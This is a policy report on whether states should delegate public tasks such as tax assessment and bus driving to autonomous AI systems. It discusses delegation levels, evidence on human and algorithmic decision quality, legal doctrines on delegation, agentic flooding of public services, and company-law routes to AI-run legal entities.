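# Should governments delegate public tasks to autonomous AI systems, and which state functions must remain human?

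## What it means for a state to hand a task to an AI system

When a public authority delegates a task to an AI system, it hands over both the performance of the task and the choices the task involves. As early as 1967, Robert McBride's book *The Automated State* predicted that public authorities would do more as machines stored and processed more data, and that new legal problems would follow. *A Tale of Two Automated States* (Bello y Villarino, 2023) recounts that this disruption did not come and that legal systems coped fairly well with office computers. AI may yet cause the disruption, because software can now choose its own steps towards a goal instead of following steps that a programmer wrote.

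In 2017, Bayern, Burri and four other lawyers put the question in its present form. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* examines how the company law of the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom might let an AI system act through a legal entity (an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name). In one short passage, the lawyers imagined a government founding such an entity to outsource public tasks to it. They wrote that AI might soon steer public buses. Many countries had already automated much of tax assessment, so entrusting it to an AI inside its own legal entity seemed "a plausible eventual step", and the pressure to save taxpayers' money was already pushing governments that way. They asked whether citizens have a right to a human driver, or to talk to a human tax official at some point, and whether the law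 must define "essential tasks of the state that must be fulfilled by human beings". They left both questions open. They were describing what the law allows, and said they took no position on whether it should allow it.

### Why a bus ride is unlike a tax bill

A bus ride is a service that private firms also sell. Passengers choose to board, and those who get hurt can usually claim compensation whether a city or a company runs the bus. A tax bill, by contrast, is an exercise of coercive power, meaning the state's power to impose duties, take money or property, or restrict liberty without consent. People can't opt out of a tax bill or shop around for a better one, and the state can seize the wages of a person who ignores it. Whether a machine may issue the bill is therefore a question of authority as well as quality, because even a correctly calculated bill could come from an issuer with no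 right to send it.

A driverless bus, however, poses more physical danger than an automated tax office. A tax office that overcharges someone can repay the money with interest, although the repayment may come too late to save their business. No repayment can undo a collision with a cyclist. A person who objects to both systems therefore needs two arguments, because the natural reason for wanting a human driver is safety, while the natural reason for wanting a human in the tax office is legitimacy.

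Most public bodies both provide services and coerce people in the course of a day. Bus operators impose penalty fares on people who travel without a ticket, and tax offices run helplines. The distinction between service and coercion therefore applies to particular acts, not to whole agencies.

### The terms

A *public task* is work that the state performs or guarantees for the public, from assessing taxes to running buses. A city that pays a private firm to run its buses still has a public task, because it must make sure they run.

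An *administrative decision* is a public authority's binding ruling on an individual case, such as a tax bill or a benefit refusal. Steering a bus involves thousands of choices an hour, but none of them is a ruling of this kind, so rules written for automated decisions mostly don't cover driverless buses.

Some administrative decisions are *rule-bound*, meaning that the law fixes the result once the facts are known. The standard example is the tax due on a given taxable income. *Discretion* is an official's legal freedom to choose between several lawful results, such as whether to let a taxpayer in difficulty pay by instalments or to waive a penalty for a late return. Much of administration falls between the two. The law may prescribe a single result but make it depend on a vague term, such as whether an expense was "necessary" for someone's work. An official then has to exercise judgement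 without having any legal freedom to choose. How much of the state's work counts as suitable for automation depends on how such cases are classified.

Discretion also includes designing policy, not only applying it case by case. Bello y Villarino argues that the law can accommodate AI far more easily when the state is executing policy than when it is designing it. He gives the example of Barcelona, which is building a digital twin, a data-driven copy of the city, to help with decisions on traffic and planning. According to reports he cites, a run of the twin showed that the city's limited-traffic blocks brought almost no improvement in air pollution, one of the main reasons for creating them. Nobody had delegated the decision to the model, but he asks whether a government is still free to choose a policy that a model can show is worse than an alternative on some measures and better on none.

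*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. An AI system can produce an explanation, often a fluent one, but it cannot bear consequences such as losing a job or pension. Accountability for its decisions therefore has to rest with someone else: the minister, the head of the agency, the supplier, or the official who approved the system. Bello y Villarino suggests that civil-law countries may find this easier because their law attributes a decision to the "organ" of the state that issued it rather than to the individual bureaucrat. This rule determines which body answers in court, but people in that body may still be unable to explain why the system refused a particular application.

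### Rules, statistics and agents

In government, the term "AI" covers systems that have little in common. In *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, Parazzoli and Monge (2026) cite Jonathan Rystrom and colleagues' review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government. Most did not specify the system they studied, and many drew general conclusions about AI that their system could not support.

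Fixed-rule software applies rules that people have written in advance. The same inputs always give the same output, and a programmer can trace an error to a line of code. A statistical model uses patterns in past cases to produce a score or a probability, such as the chance that a tax return understates income. It can be right more often than an experienced inspector, but the correlations behind its score are not legal grounds for deciding a particular case.

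AI agents are the newest kind. Most are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that split up a complex objective and pursue it over long periods with minimal human supervision. This report counts both as autonomous AI systems, meaning systems that choose their own steps with little or no human direction of each one. A driverless bus also counts, though the software that recognises a pedestrian and picks a path around one is mostly built differently.

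A machine's sophistication does not indicate how much the state has delegated to it. A simple calculator program can issue binding tax bills that no official looks at, while a very capable agent may only suggest wording for a letter.

### Five steps of delegation

Governance theorists describe the transfer of governmental decisions to outside actors as a continuum, and Bello y Villarino applies this idea to machines. Dividing the continuum into steps makes cases easier to compare. Some of the examples below describe arrangements that no state has yet tried.

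| Step | Tax example | Bus example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The machine advises | Software flags a return as doubtful; an inspector decides whether to open it | A warning system alerts the driver to a cyclist; the driver brakes |
| 2. The machine drafts and an official signs | Software prepares the assessment; an official checks it and issues it | The bus steers itself; a safety driver at the wheel watches and can take over |
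| 3. The machine decides, with human review on request | The bill goes out unseen; an official reconsiders it if the taxpayer objects | Nobody drives; a passenger can call a control room, where a person can stop the bus |
| 4. The machine decides alone | Software issues the bill and also rules on the objection | The bus deals with every situation itself, emergencies included, and nobody watches |
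| 5. The machine runs the service through its own legal entity | An AI-run entity holds the mandate to assess, buys data and computing power, and is the defendant when a taxpayer sues | An AI-run entity holds the contract for the route, leases the buses, sets the timetable and hires mechanics |

For administrative law, the sharpest distinction is whether an official signs the decision. Without that signature, the decision is fully automated. It takes effect before any human has considered the case, and a human looks at it only if a citizen asks. People who do not notice that they have been billed incorrectly will not ask. Even when an official does sign, the signature proves only that the official had the chance to look at the case.

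Buses fit the middle of the scale less well than tax does, because an official can take a week over a draft assessment, while a safety driver may have a second or two to react. Human review, the reconsideration of an automated decision after the event, also can't undo a collision the way it can cancel a tax bill. Bus passengers therefore depend on human oversight by someone who can stop the bus while it is moving, or on testing before it carries anyone.

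The last step is an AI-run entity, whose acts an AI system determines in place of human managers. A tax authority whose software decides cases alone still has a human head who holds the budget and can switch the software off, but an AI-run entity has no such person inside it. Company law in some American states may already permit such entities, through an operating agreement that adopts a program's output as the company's own acts. Bayern and colleagues noted in 2017 that people in many countries already struggled to reach a human being at the tax office. They expected AI-run entities to lengthen the "computer loop", possibly until the human operator disappeared from it.

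Before moving up a step, a state must decide whether the machine has to outperform the average official or the officials with the best records, whether equal performance at lower cost is enough, and how far officials should stay free to override it. Bello y Villarino thinks existing legal principles can handle such questions, since the reasoning resembles a decision to contract a public service out to a private firm. The comparison fits transport better than taxation, because states routinely contract out transport but seldom contract out the power to tax.

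### Governments and AI agents in 2026

Most governments use AI, and most give it only limited autonomy. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found it in at least one area of government in 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed; Germany and the United States did not take part. Thirty-one countries used it for internal processes, 27 in public services and 13 in policymaking. Generative AI, which produces text and images, mostly helped officials draft, search and summarise, and governments preferred such uses to fully automated decisions. Checks were less common than AI use. Only 14 countries required a risk assessment before a system went live, 11 audited systems afterwards, and 8 had a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, so it largely predates the spread of AI agents.

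*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, September 2026) describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act in pursuit of goals. A person sets the goal and the boundaries, and the system plans the steps and uses other tools and systems to carry them out. The members of this new group, who come from governments in different parts of the world, did not expect agentic AI to develop identically in each of their countries. They agreed that it could bring real value to public services, but that its capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to govern them. On this description, the official stops handling cases and instead writes the limits within which a machine handles them, which is full delegation even where somebody can still step in.

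Organisations using agents were more cautious that autumn. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) summarised interviews with practitioners in 25 public and private organisations across 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They used agents where the work was structured, where someone could validate the outcome, and where errors were limited or reversible. Many also made the agent stop at set points for human approval. One government department uses an agent to sort incoming correspondence and work out which legal provisions apply to a query. Preparing a tax bill meets the three conditions fairly well, but driving a bus in traffic does not, because the errors may be neither limited nor reversible.

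Some governments want to go much further. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt it. The cabinet has since approved a first list of services and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, the Dubai Media Office also reported. The target measures coverage, so a service can count towards it even if officials still sign the decisions. Parazzoli and Monge note that Ukraine's Diia.AI assistant already carries out government services through a chat window. Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities so that the state can track their decisions,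 as Aldane reported in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI*. These identities would show which agent acted, but a human would still have to answer for the act.

The best agents of late 2026 plan and carry out long pieces of work on a computer. They find and repair security flaws, handle correspondence, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluator METR, describes a common way to measure this ability. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds 50 per cent or 80 per cent of the time. Neither rate would be acceptable for a tax authority that sends out millions of bills, since even the higher one would leave a fifth of them wrong.

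Fewer tests cover tax, and they date quickly. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) gave leading models all the information needed to calculate a set of simplified US federal income tax returns. The models got fewer than a third right, misusing tax tables and making arithmetic errors. Those models are now several generations old, and an agent can avoid many of these mistakes by using fixed-rule software for the calculations. Gathering the facts is harder to delegate. DAPLab, at Columbia University, tests this by withholding some of each taxpayer's facts, so that the agent has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for it. It reported that filing remained challenging for the nine models it tested.

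### The rival answers

People have given several answers to the 2017 question. One is that the state should delegate any task machines do better, even a coercive one, because it owes citizens good decisions rather than human ones. Some would go further, to the top of the scale, and let an AI system run a public service through its own legal entity. A more conservative view, which a good deal of existing law supports, is that the state should automate fixed rules and leave discretion to officials. Others defend reserved functions, which are state functions that humans must perform however well machines could do them. Another proposal is to keep the machine but give each citizen a right to reach a human official.

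These positions rest on different values, but they also depend on facts. The case for delegation depends on whether automated tax assessment and driverless transport have in practice produced fewer errors and injuries than people did. A right to a human official gives little protection if the official tends to accept whatever the machine has produced, which is known as automation bias. Every position short of a ban depends on whether a state that has handed over a task can still correct the system, change its supplier or take the work back after the officials who knew how to do it have retired.

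## The case for delegating whatever machines do better

The boldest answer to the 2017 question starts from what the state owes its citizens and treats the choice between officials and machines as secondary. Someone who applies for a disability benefit needs the right decision, needs the same decision as a neighbour in the same position, and needs it before the rent falls due. If a machine would do better on all three counts, the applicant has reason to resent being kept waiting for a person. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

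1. The state owes people correct, equal and prompt treatment.
2. For many public tasks, machines can now provide more of it than human officials do.
3. Human officials are inconsistent, and outsiders can seldom inspect how they reach their decisions.
4. An agency that deploys a machine stays responsible for what the machine does, so delegation costs citizens no protection.
5. A state that refuses to delegate such tasks therefore wrongs the people whom the machine would have served better.

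Advocates of delegation compare machines with the officials who do the work now, and those officials make mistakes. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point to well-documented errors and biases in public administration, which come from human cognition and group decision-making and have at times led to major tragedies.

Few would dispute that the state owes people correct, equal and prompt treatment. It may also owe them other things, such as a hearing or an official who answers for the result, and better output does not provide accountability. Correctness, equality and speed can also conflict. An agency can decide faster by asking for less evidence, and can treat cases more equally by ignoring circumstances that ought to matter. Choosing how much accuracy to give up for speed is a political decision, however good the machine is.

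### How much human officials disagree

American asylum cases allow an unusually direct test of human consistency, because officials often receive them at random. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, from the nonpartisan data-research project TRAC, compares this to a drug trial with judges in place of treatments. Over enough cases, each judge should get an equivalent mix of applicants, so if one judge grants asylum far more often than a colleague in the same court, the merits of the cases can't explain the gap.

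*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) studied all four levels of the US asylum system, using data that included 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. It compared officials in the same office who had each decided many applications from the same country. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68 per cent. Grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and previous career, neither of which affects whether an applicant faces persecution.

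The gaps have not closed since. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. In San Francisco, the most generous judge granted 97.1 per cent of applications and the strictest granted 4.8 per cent. Differences in caseload can explain part of this range, since some judges hear more applicants who are in detention or have no lawyer, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 points.

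These figures show that some judges must be getting many cases wrong, but not which judges or what the correct grant rate is. More agreement would not necessarily mean more accuracy. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026, which left them little room to disagree. The Trump administration had replaced much of the bench, but sitting judges also began denying more cases. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, by an average of 33 percentage points.

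Supporters of delegation can cite that shift as evidence that human judges offered applicants little protection against a change of political mood. Opponents can answer that the government had to hire, dismiss and persuade hundreds of people over many months, whereas it could have changed every outcome overnight by altering a setting in a single model.

Machines are easier to test than people. An agency can run the same case through software a thousand times, changing only the applicant's nationality, and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do this with a judge. Mullainathan, an economist, and a co-author note that the same judge also treats cases differently from day to day, which psychologists call "noise". But a judge can write down reasons for an appeal court to examine. Testing a system on a thousand altered files can reveal bias, but a refused applicant cannot learn from the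 test why the system refused them.

### Whether a machine would have decided better

Disagreement among officials shows room for improvement, but to show that a machine would do better, researchers need to know how its decisions would have turned out. The classic attempt concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make that prediction from past cases. In their simulation, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to about 42 per cent without increasing crime.

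Those estimates had to account for missing data. Researchers can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done. Suppose the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed. His file may look harmless, but the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file. If so, assuming he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files would make the algorithm look better than it is.

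Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour they knew, and let the algorithm pick more of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. They could then compare the crime that remained under each method without guessing how the people jailed by lenient judges would have behaved. The analysis also suggested that judges made mistakes by responding to noise as if it were a signal.

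The method works only because human judges disagree. If one algorithm decided every case by one standard, no lenient judges would supply the missing outcomes, and researchers would find it much harder to check the algorithm. A state that delegates such decisions would have to keep some variation on purpose, for instance by releasing a few borderline defendants at random, and justify that to the victims if a released defendant committed a crime.

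A measurable outcome may also differ from the law's purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues recognized that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequality, while an algorithm predicts only the outcome it was built for. They reported that every category of crime fell in their simulations and that racial disparities could fall too. These results address both concerns, but a bail judge also has to weigh the liberty of a person whom no court has convicted. Better predictions would help a judge decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who may be innocent for a month, but no one can settle that question with crime statistics alone.

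Bail algorithms of this kind produce only a score, but language models can read a whole file and write a ruling, so they could take over far more of an official's work. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had put to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not; for the judges it was the other way round. Whether that makes the model preferable depends on whether officials should apply the law as written or judges have good reason to soften harsh rules, which the experiment can't settle. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and newer models may behave differently.

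Direct tests on administrative work are harder to build. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites benchmarks on which AI agents are getting better at tasks similar to government work, but adds that evaluating agents on actual government tasks remains difficult. One reason is that many administrative decisions have no agreed right answer. A tester can work out the correct figure for a tax calculation, but the nearest equivalent for a disability claim may be what a panel of experienced officials would decide, and the asylum data suggest that they might not agree.

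*Robo-Bureaucrats* (Bailey, 2016) describes software that the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced to speed up disability ratings. Decisions came faster, but the software could not detect when veterans exaggerated their symptoms, and it consistently awarded more than human raters had. Whether the ratings became less accurate depends on whether the earlier raters had been accurate or too harsh, which neither the speed of the decisions nor the size of the payments can show.

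### Using an instrument or handing over power

A machine may lack the authority to make a decision even if it would decide better than a person. Under the US Constitution, legislative power belongs to Congress. Courts let Congress pass some of it to agencies if the statute gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, but they have always assumed that a human being would receive it. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that an agency doesn't break this arrangement when it uses a machine-learning system to decide cases or select rules, because the system is an instrument and the agency has not transferred its authority to anyone.

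A learning algorithm needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of the goal it should pursue. Courts have upheld statutes that told agencies only to act in the "public interest", so Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that a goal precise enough for a computer must also be intelligible to a court. American courts are hostile to laws that hand rule-making to private companies because companies have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr argued that this objection does not apply to an algorithm, which optimises whatever objective officials give it. Officials also choose the data, can reject the result, and can switch the system off.

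The closest precedent Coglianese and Lehr found is *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*. The Federal Communications Commission limited how many radio stations one company could own in a local market, and it relied on a private firm, Arbitron, to measure those markets. The court accepted this because the commission still decided what served the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr compare an algorithm to a thermometer that food inspectors use to check how a business stores fish. Nobody thinks the inspectors have delegated their power to the thermometer. By the same reasoning, a statute that tells "the Secretary" to decide something lets the Secretary rely on software, just as it lets the Secretary rely on aides whose work the Secretary can overrule.

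The Constitution also guarantees due process before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have weighed three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to cause a mistake and how much extra safeguards would help, and what those safeguards would cost the government. An accurate, cheap algorithm does well on the last two. Coglianese and Lehr concluded that automated decisions could often pass this test, though they thought an older ruling might still require a human hearing before the state ends someone's welfare benefits. In a short summary of their article, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) also urged agencies to keep ways for officials to engage with the public with empathy.

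The thermometer comparison has weakened since 2017. Anyone can check a thermometer's reading with a second thermometer, but deciding whether someone is "unable to work" takes judgement as well as facts. More importantly, Coglianese and Lehr relied on the limits of machine learning at the time. They wrote that an algorithm could not draft a rule from scratch and that people had to supply the options it chose among. Today's AI agents can draft the options themselves and work from a goal stated in ordinary words, which leaves much more for the machine to interpret. The argument now rests on officials' power to approve, alter or stop the system, and Coglianese and Lehr accepted that people may be unable to use that power in real time when a system works very fast. They also expected courts to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024.

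Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, was more cautious about what he called "cyberdelegation", the use of computer programs to make government decisions. In *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), he agreed that such programs could make decisions more consistent and help officials understand a complex world. His main doubt was about the goal officials would give the machine. Nearly everyone wants safe food at a reasonable cost, but people disagree once an agency has to decide which factories to inspect. Using software to assign the inspectors still involves a political trade-off, but may hide the fact that anyone made one.

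Cuéllar also questioned whether human departures from strict rationality are always faults. People give more weight to one person's story than to statistics. This tendency may help officials empathize and explain their decisions to the public, though a programmer might treat it as a bias to remove. He also worried about hackers, and about agencies losing the expertise they would need to resume making decisions themselves. An agency that has rebuilt its work around software will find it expensive to change course.

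In The Regulatory Review's *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy* (2016), Cuéllar suggested closer judicial scrutiny of who made a decision, rather than a ban. American courts usually presume that an agency head acted properly and decline to ask what he or she considered. Cuéllar thought this presumption might need to change, so that accountability rests with specific officials who have recognised the risks of relying on systems too complex for them to understand fully. He also wanted courts to check whether an agency's stated reasons match the method it used. If an agency justifies freezing assets by citing a statutory threshold of suspicion, its software should not keep redefining that threshold as new data arrive.

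Coglianese and Lehr treat responsibility as something the agency keeps unless it gives it away. Cuéllar worries that it can be lost without anyone giving it up, when leaders, programmers and machines each account for part of a decision and nobody can explain the whole. The Veterans Affairs raters illustrate his concern. They could override the software, but in 2014 they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of 1.4 million rating decisions. According to Bailey, managers pressed them to accept its ratings, and every override went to a supervisor. Those incentives make it hard to believe that the raters agreed so often because the software was nearly always right.

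Calo and Citron raise a related objection in *The Automated Administrative State*. They argue that American agencies hold great power because people trust them to respond expertly and nimbly to changing conditions. An agency that hands its judgement to software weakens its claim to that power, particularly when nobody there can explain the software's results. A supporter of delegation could reply that choosing and testing software also takes expertise, but that reply depends on agencies hiring and keeping people who have it.

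### When applications outrun the staff

The argument about promptness has become more urgent because citizens now have AI too. A person who would once have given up on a complicated appeal can get a chatbot to write it in minutes. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan call the result "agentic flooding", in which AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

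Schmitz and colleagues searched for such cases in 13 areas of government in 12 countries. Language models proposed and researched candidates, and a human reviewer checked them. The search began with 2,288 services and ended with 84 potential cases in 11 countries. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 cases. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used language models to produce text with little effort, then usually handled the rest of the process themselves.

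Schmitz and colleagues think flooding is probably widespread, but they do not claim to know how common it is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the cases included figures over time, and some of the increases they chart began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials may wrongly blame AI for an increase or overlook its role in one. The strain so far has been moderate, and the researchers consider an outright breakdown of services unlikely.

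They worry more about how governments will cope. The quickest way to reduce demand is to make applying harder, through fees, compulsory appointments or the closure of online channels. These measures work, but they deter poorer and less confident people most. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. Governments had introduced obstacles like these in 14 of the 84 cases. In 21, they had adopted their own AI tools, nearly all of which handled a single step, such as spotting forged medical certificates.

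The most practical argument for delegation is that insisting on human staff could harm the people it is supposed to protect, if the alternative to a machine that reads every application is a fee that stops some people from applying. But governments usually have other options. They can replace free text with structured forms, verify applicants' identity, or pay some benefits automatically without an application, and none of this requires an AI agent to decide anything. Such reforms take years and often need new laws, so they help only governments that start before applications surge. The case for using machines to read and sort applications is therefore stronger than the case for letting them decide the outcome. Quick automated decisions might even increase the number of applications by making it more worthwhile to apply.

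### What an agentic state would look like

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest plan for delegation on this scale, written by people who have worked on digital government. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia. The white paper compares the expected change to the invention of modern bureaucracy in the nineteenth century and discusses ten functions of government in turn.

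| Function | What AI agents would do |
|---|---|
| Services to the public | Put together a service for each person's situation; after a storm, one request could start an insurance claim, a relief application and an inspection |
| Internal casework | Decide routine cases against set targets and pass only the most complex or novel ones to officials |
| Data | Combine government records with private data where people consent, under access rules for each field |
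| Crisis response | Spot early signs, simulate emergencies and take the first steps before people can react |
| Compliance | Check a company's live data and tell the regulator only whether it complies |
| Policy and rules | Adjust detailed rules and thresholds to meet goals that legislators have set |
| Leadership | Show leaders how services perform, while leaders define goals precisely enough for machines to pursue |
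| Workforce | Take over routine work in mixed teams, leaving judgement and empathy to people |
| Technology | Run on shared systems for identity and payments, with a register of approved agents and a way to shut each one down |
| Procurement | Find suppliers, draft tenders and negotiate, while the state pays for results instead of staff hours or software |

The casework proposals include sample targets. One agent would approve 90 per cent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another would process routine benefit claims with more than 97 per cent accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. At exactly 97 per cent, an agency handling a million claims would get 30,000 wrong. That could be a large improvement or a serious harm, depending on how many its officials get wrong today and how easily people can get mistakes corrected.

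The rule-making proposal goes furthest, because it delegates policy as well as individual decisions. Legislators would set broad goals, and agents would change specific requirements with little or no human involvement. Cuéllar's objection applies here, since most political disagreement is about the details. Ilves and colleagues want records of each agent's reasoning, a legal link between every agent and a responsible person or institution, and a way for people to contest high-risk decisions. They leave open when an agent's output becomes a legitimate public act, and whether people who want a human official should have to wait longer or pay. Their paper was a first version and did not cover AI safety or ethics in depth. A successor in October 2025 extended the scheme to twelve functions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*.

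The plan is also hard to reconcile with the argument for equal treatment. Ilves and colleagues want government to be personalised instead of "consistent and formulaic". Personalisation is welcome when it gives someone a form in their own language, but if an agent applies "nuanced judgment" to two similar permit applications and reaches different results, the problem seen in the asylum figures returns. An agency could limit this by letting agents vary how they deal with people but not what those people are entitled to. That distinction would be easier to maintain for a tax bill than for a service that an agent puts together from scratch.

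The United Arab Emirates, with its two-year plan to move half of government to AI agents, has come closest to adopting such a programme nationally. The Dubai Media Office has so far reported only preparations, and ministers under pressure to move fast have a reason to automate whatever is easiest. To support the case for delegation, the government would need to publish error rates and waiting times from before and after the change, along with how often appeals succeed, because it could meet its target and still leave citizens no better off.

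### Whether refusing to delegate wrongs anyone

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than officials may still make different ones. Imagine that officials wrongly refuse 80 out of every 1,000 valid claims and a machine wrongly refuses 50, of which 30 are claims that the officials would have refused too. Delegation then helps 50 people and harms 20 whom an official would have treated correctly. Whichever the state chooses, some people can complain that the other would have treated them correctly. The machine makes fewer errors overall, but if most of the 20 share a trait, such as an irregular work history or poor command of the language, the state has moved its errors onto a group that may be least able to challenge them.

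The argument also assumes that officials will keep working as they do now. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, who documented the asylum disparities, recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals. If such reforms would bring human decisions up to the machine's standard at a reasonable cost, a state could adopt them and keep its officials without wronging anyone. But if they would cost far more than the machine or take years, people waiting for decisions would have a real grievance.

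The case for delegation is therefore strongest where the law has a clear aim, a tester can establish the right answer, and no single group bears the new mistakes. Much tax calculation meets these conditions. Asylum meets them badly, even though human officials have such a poor record of deciding it. Benefit and permit decisions form a large middle ground, where the case for delegation depends on figures that an agency can collect before it buys any software. It can do so by having a second official decide a random sample of old cases without seeing the first result.

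## Giving an AI system its own legal entity to run a public service

Lawmakers did not write company law with AI-run entities in mind, but the American law professor Shawn Bayern, one of the lawyers who asked the 2017 question, had already worked out how existing rules might allow a company with no human managers.

### How a company can lose its last human member

The limited liability company (LLC) is an American business form whose owners, known as members, do not have to pay the company's debts. State law lays down few rules on how an LLC makes decisions. It leaves most of this to an operating agreement, a contract that the members write themselves. Bayern and colleagues set out five steps:

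1. One person founds an LLC and files the paperwork with a state.
2. As its only member, the founder adopts an operating agreement.
3. The agreement provides that the company will act as a particular software system determines, subject to any conditions the founder chooses.
4. The founder transfers to the company whatever equipment the system needs.
5. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

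The result may be a company that exists indefinitely with no people in it and can hire a lawyer if it has to go to court. This does not require any legislature to grant rights to AI systems, because the company is the legal person and the software only determines what the company does.

Bayern calls the underlying principle the equivalence of algorithm and agreement. An ordinary operating agreement can already tie a company's acts to outside events, such as by committing it to buy copper whenever the price falls below a set level. A longer agreement could contain hundreds of such rules, and a program is also a set of rules, so an agreement can adopt the program's output. The software's intelligence makes no legal difference, because an agreement could adopt the state of a thermostat in the same way. A court could therefore apply the agreement without deciding whether machines think or deserve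 rights.

The founder's withdrawal is the most legally vulnerable step. LLC statutes were often not written for companies that are meant to have no members, and their rules for memberless companies mainly cover temporary gaps, such as the period after a sole owner dies. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set in the operating agreement. Bayern and colleagues acknowledged that their method would turn a temporary arrangement into a permanent one, and a court might refuse to accept it. A founder could avoid the risk by remaining a member, but would then keep the power to rewrite the agreement.

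### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

The other three countries in the study are less open to such companies, mostly because their laws require a human somewhere in the structure.

A German limited company, or GmbH, can lose its only member, for instance by inheriting its own shares. Most German scholars think a memberless GmbH can exist only until someone winds it up. One of their main arguments is that it has nobody to make decisions, but this argument is weaker if an AI system can make them. However, the GmbH statute allows only natural persons to serve as managing directors, which excludes AI systems.

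Swiss companies need human directors too. A Swiss foundation never has members, which seems to make it more suitable for an AI system, but it must have human trustees, normally at least three, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Directors and trustees may let software make the decisions, although a court might then hold them liable as if they had decided themselves. A shareholder could promise to cover a director's losses, and the director would then do little more than sign documents.

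British law requires every company to have at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership needs only two members, and both may be companies. Their agreement could treat a program's acts as the partnership's own. In theory, both members could even withdraw at the same moment, leaving only the software to run the partnership. The partnership would probably not last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. Nobody would remain to sign the annual accounts either, so the registrar might eventually strike it off.

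These obstacles are useful for a public service because the director whom the law requires is someone a city can instruct and an injured passenger can sue.

### Whether one permissive country would be enough

A country that forbids AI-run entities might still have to recognise one from abroad. Burri (2017) argued in *Free Movement of Algorithms* that EU member states would have to recognise one from another member state, because the EU treaties guarantee freedom of establishment, the right of a company from one member state to do business in the others. In the 1999 *Centros* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of an English company, even though a Danish couple had founded the company to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. By the same reasoning, one member state that allowed AI-run companies could open the whole EU market to them.

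Burri allows an exception where no human controls the company. There might then be nobody to punish under criminal law, so a member state may require the company to name a responsible natural person, for instance on its letterhead or in a register. Refusing to recognise the company at all would go further than necessary and breach EU law.

The exception is hard to apply to the companies it covers. If no human controls the system, the person named on the letterhead cannot prevent its offences, and criminal law normally punishes people only for their own fault. The company would have to either give that person real power over the system, in which case a human would control it, or pay someone to take the blame.

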